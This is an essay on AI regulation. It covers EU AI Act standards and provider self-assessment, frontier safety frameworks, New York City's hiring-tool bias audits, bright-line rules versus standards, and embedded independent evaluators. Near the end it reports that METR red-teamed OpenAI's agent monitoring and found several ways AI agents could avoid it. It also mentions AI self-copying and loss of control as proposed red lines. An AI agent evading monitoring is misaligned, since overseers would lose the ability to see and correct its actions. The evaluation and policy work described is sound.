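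The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so it concerns how the company is organized more than how its product affects people. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and had its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The risk management standard, which bears most directly on what "acceptable" means, went out for comment as a draft only in May 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment the same month, and its publication is planned for January 2027.

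CEN and CENELEC were under pressure to go faster. In an October 2025 update, they said they would skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation went well, and would deal with comments from that consultation in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Still, a trade union that finds a flaw in a draft may have to wait until the next version for a correction, and companies could rely on the first version in the meantime.

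### Why regulators trust the seller

EU law has allowed manufacturers to check many of their own products since the 1980s, and the system has worked fairly well for goods such as toys and machinery. Public bodies would struggle to hire enough experts to examine every AI system before sale. Notified bodies are already short of staff. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed the head of a health technology company, who said the bodies that assess medical devices were overworked and too few. They also interviewed Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, who defended standards on the practical ground that programmers know what to do with a technical standard but not with a statute.

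Authorities can also intervene after a provider has assessed itself. They can demand the provider's file, order it to withdraw a tool, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies. Under Article 82, they must act even against a system that complies with the Act if they find that it endangers people's rights. In *Leopold*, by contrast, the court accepted the employer's policy despite its known flaws. If authorities used Article 82 actively, much of the endogeneity critique would no longer apply.

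A regulator would first have to learn that something was wrong, which is harder with hiring tools than with toys. A parent can see that a toy has broken, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection and cannot compare scores with other applicants. Regulators will therefore receive few useful complaints about hiring tools. Equality bodies could help by examining providers' documents. The omnibus confirms that equality bodies can obtain these documents, but their requests under the Act now go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

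### What companies were doing before the deadline

Hacker and colleagues give an early view of how companies understand these duties, based on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The German AI Association supported the study. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the results cannot show how common any attitude is.

Some companies were putting off full compliance until supervisors were in place. Others described their products in ways that made the Act seem less likely to apply, and postponed a definitive technical classification. A manager at an industrial engineering company said one option under discussion was to meet certain basic requirements and assume that the penalties could not then be too severe, though the manager thought this was the wrong approach. Customers had begun to write the Act into contracts,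 though not very helpfully. One supplier of medical software had seen tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply, now or in the future.

This resembles the managerialization that Edelman described. But one interviewee worked for Empion, a recruitment technology company that had already analyzed its risks, validated its systems and built testing into its products. The interviewee called the requirements "by no means unfeasible", but complained that companies that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage while nobody enforced it. If that is right, weak enforcement could discourage the companies that would otherwise have done more than the paperwork.

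The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. A private committee was writing the standards, so its delays helped postpone the law. Kolain accused large technology companies of deliberately slowing the standards process and then citing the delay as a reason to postpone the Act. The study contains no independent evidence for this, and smaller companies had their own reason to want more time, since without standards they would have to pay lawyers to interpret the Act.

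The omnibus also clarified that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most AI products change often, so the exception may not last long for any one tool, but the provider will usually be the first to decide whether a change is significant.

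### When the developer writes the test

The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have even more room to define their duties. They publish safety frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then made them part of the law, much as Waldman describes for privacy assessments.

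In the EU, this happened through a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. Independent experts drafted the code with more than a thousand participants. Kaminski and Selbst cite a report that AI companies had privileged access to drafts and lobbied intensely, but conclude that the Commission withstood the pressure. They also point out that a developer may be able to follow the code even if a stricter harmonised standard appears later. Under the omnibus, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so signing protects a developer less than following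 a harmonised standard would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. The maximum fine per violation is small for these companies, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

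New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to California's law, although it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this substantive rule and brought the act closer to California's law.

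## Bright-line rules and independent checks as alternatives

Unlike the EU AI Act, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* does not let companies check their own hiring software. Employers may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers have had to comply since July 2023.

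The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.60. The employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum. A bright-line rule with a floor of 0.80 would require the tool to pass at least 32 percent of women if it still passed 40 percent of men. The 0.80 threshold comes from a rule of thumb in federal discrimination guidelines, which treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination.

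### What New York learned from its audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rent the same software, with one giving its score 60 percent of the weight in a decision and the interview 40 percent, and the other doing the reverse. Only the first would need an audit, and an applicant could not tell the two apart.

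An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", since outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools altogether. Their applicants may not be better off, because human recruiters do not have to publish their selection rates.

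Employers also have a reason not to publish a low ratio, because a figure such as 0.60 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for a repeated violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year.

The risk of a fine was small anyway. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department has agreed to most of the recommended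 changes.

The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to keep organized records of their compliance efforts and to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which keeps the findings confidential. Such a review may well lead an employer to correct mistakes. But the firm's advice also resembles the professional advice that Edelman described, because it treats a law about publishing results mainly as a legal risk to manage in private.

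The published audits are not very informative either. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find by November 2024, and 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.80, because the 53 percent counts audits rather than individual ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of being low, about 70 percent of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

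In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also criticizes the city's rules for letting auditors decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce the scores that they then checked for bias, so their results do not show whether the hiring tool is biased.

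### The case for bright lines

If the law set a floor of 0.80, an employer could not defend a ratio of 0.60 by showing that it had followed a careful process. An inspector with reliable data could prove the violation from two percentages, which would help an agency that struggled to review 32 documents. The employer would also have to fix the tool or stop using it, whereas under current law a rejected applicant has to notice the published ratio and find a lawyer.

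Three American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made a similar argument for AI in general in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023). They called for rules that are easy to administer and hard to evade, including bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing. They also wanted companies to prove, at each stage of a system's life, that it is not harmful. These demands differ more than the framework suggests, because an inspector can enforce a ban without measuring harm, but a duty to prove that a system is harmless requires someone to decide how much proof is enough. If the company decides, the duty has the same weakness as the AI Act's "acceptable" risk.

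In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The organizers gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission, but left governments to negotiate the actual limits, which is the hardest part of writing a bright-line rule. Leaving the limits open probably made it easier to collect signatures.

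Waldman and Cohen supplied much of the critique of procedural law, but few of their remedies are bright lines. Waldman wants to let the FTC or a new privacy agency write specific rules, and to let people sue over products with poor privacy design. Private lawsuits helped bring seat belts and stronger frames to cars. Companies would also owe their users duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, as doctors owe their patients.

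A duty of care requires "reasonable" precautions, and Edelman's cycle begins with vague words like this. Waldman answers that courts have centuries of experience applying the reasonableness standard and that a company cannot meet it just by copying its competitors. But the judges in Edelman's employment cases were also free to ask whether a procedure worked, and many did not. Waldman concedes that such duties could still be undermined and that there is probably no single quick fix.

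Cohen is more skeptical of these duties. In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, an essay for the Knight Institute, Cohen writes that people trust a desk chair not to collapse, but if it does, discussing material tolerances is more useful than discussing the sitter's relationship with the manufacturer. Cohen wants similarly concrete requirements for how digital products are designed, run and monitored. Companies that broke them would have to give up the resulting profits, and senior executives could be personally liable. Ordinary fines may not be enough for the largest companies, since even the record $5 billion that Facebook paid in 2019 was about a month's revenue.

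*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules with numerical limits that an agency can adjust. For example, the agency could limit how many times people can repost a message, observe the effect on harmful viral content, and then raise or lower the limit. It could also require testing before a product's release and ban some practices entirely.

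### When clear rules fail

The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) when a precise rule is worth its cost. A precise rule is expensive to write because regulators have to work out its content in advance. A vague standard is cheaper to write but more expensive to apply, because every company needs advice about what it means and every court has to interpret it. If a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper overall after 100 cases.

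The case for a precise rule is stronger for hiring tools, which many employers use for similar decisions, than for the most capable AI models. Only a few companies build those models, and each generation may pose new dangers, so a regulator could spend years writing a rule for a situation that arises once. Bans on catastrophic uses may still be worth writing, because a court cannot repair the damage afterwards.

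Even a ban needs interpretation. The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act are the nearest thing in EU law to AI red lines, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue. One of them forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. Under the guidelines, a call center may not track its employees' emotions by analyzing their voices, but the ban does not cover its customers' voices. Software that infers emotions from written text also falls outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. An employer could therefore comply with the ban by monitoring workers' messages instead of their voices.

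Some of the other bans are not really bright lines. The ban on manipulative systems, for instance, applies only if the system causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm." Companies will dispute what that phrase means, though a public body has at least explained the bans in advance.

Numerical limits leave less to interpret but go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this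 comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model below it, but designation requires a judgment about that particular model. Adjustable numbers of the kind Cohen and colleagues propose would help, but an American agency takes about four years on average to make a rule under the usual procedure. Cohen and colleagues want to replace that procedure with a faster one, but companies could then lobby each time the agency reconsidered a number.

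Companies can also meet a numerical limit while defeating its purpose. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, describes how this happened with diesel engines. American regulators limited emissions of nitrogen oxides and measured them in a standard laboratory test. In the 1990s, truck engine makers programmed their engines to run cleanly under test conditions but to save fuel and pollute more on the highway. Seven manufacturers settled with the government in 1998 over 1.3 million engines. Volkswagen later installed software that recognized the test, and its cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road.

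The limits were still of some use in the diesel cases. Once researchers had measured Volkswagen's cars on the road, the company could not argue that its engineers had followed a reasonable process. The weak point was the test, which manufacturers could predict.

An impact ratio would be easier to manipulate than an engine test. A tool that scores applicants at random passes every group at about the same rate, so its ratio is close to 1, even though it cannot identify good employees. The employer in the first example could also reach 0.80 by passing 30 percent of men instead of 40, without passing any more women. A rule would also have to require that the tool predict job performance, which is harder to express as one number.

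When a group is small, a strict floor could also prohibit a tool because of one applicant. In the sample audit in New York City's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If it selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, but a floor with that exception would not protect those groups.

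Illinois adopted a substantive rule with no numerical threshold. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Employers cannot satisfy this rule by adjusting a ratio, but courts will have to decide what counts as discrimination, as they do under Title VII.

A numerical threshold also does little if the company controls how it is measured. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Developers compile the test questions themselves, at least 500 of each kind, so a developer could pass with a poorly protected model by choosing easy questions.

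### Who writes the test, who pays and who can stop the product

Legislators can also keep procedural duties but have someone outside the company make the judgment. New York City's Local Law 144 does this only in part. The city defines the impact ratio, but the employer or the software vendor pays the auditor, and nobody can stop the use of a hiring tool because of a bad result.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own safety framework. But if the auditor checks against that framework, the developer still sets the standard. A developer that hires and pays its auditor can also favor a lenient one. And an annual audit may come too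 late to affect a model's release, since developers often put out several models a year.

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without being legally required to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

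These evaluators write many of their own tests, and METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways OpenAI's AI agents could avoid monitoring. It also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. As a result, OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

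The redactions seriously limit outside scrutiny. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it. A bank examiner, by contrast, reports to a regulator that can see the confidential evidence and act on it. The embedded evaluators cannot stop a release, and the companies could decline to renew their access.

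The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose compulsory outside checking of AI companies, including Anthropic. A government would set the result it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would develop the tests and compete on cost and efficiency. A company could switch regulators, but a regulator that failed to achieve the government's result could lose its license.

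Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch to an agency that gave more generous ratings. Private regulators could face the same pressure to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a license to prevent this, which requires a government that can tell when a private regulator is failing. For self-driving cars, the government can count accidents. Similar outside counts made diversity programs more effective.

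But their main example is the risk that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon, and a government cannot wait for attacks to happen and then count them. They would have an expert panel decide whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. That phrase is vague too, although a public panel, rather than the developer, would interpret it.

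Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government the power to block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its discretion. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could do work similar to METR's without the company's invitation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

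A bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would give the government a narrower power, letting officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). If the evidence about a new model were inconclusive, the developer could release it under Anthropic's draft but would have to wait for the regulator's approval under Schiff's bill. Requiring approval would protect the public better against a developer's optimism, but it would also let an understaffed or overcautious regulator hold back a safe model.
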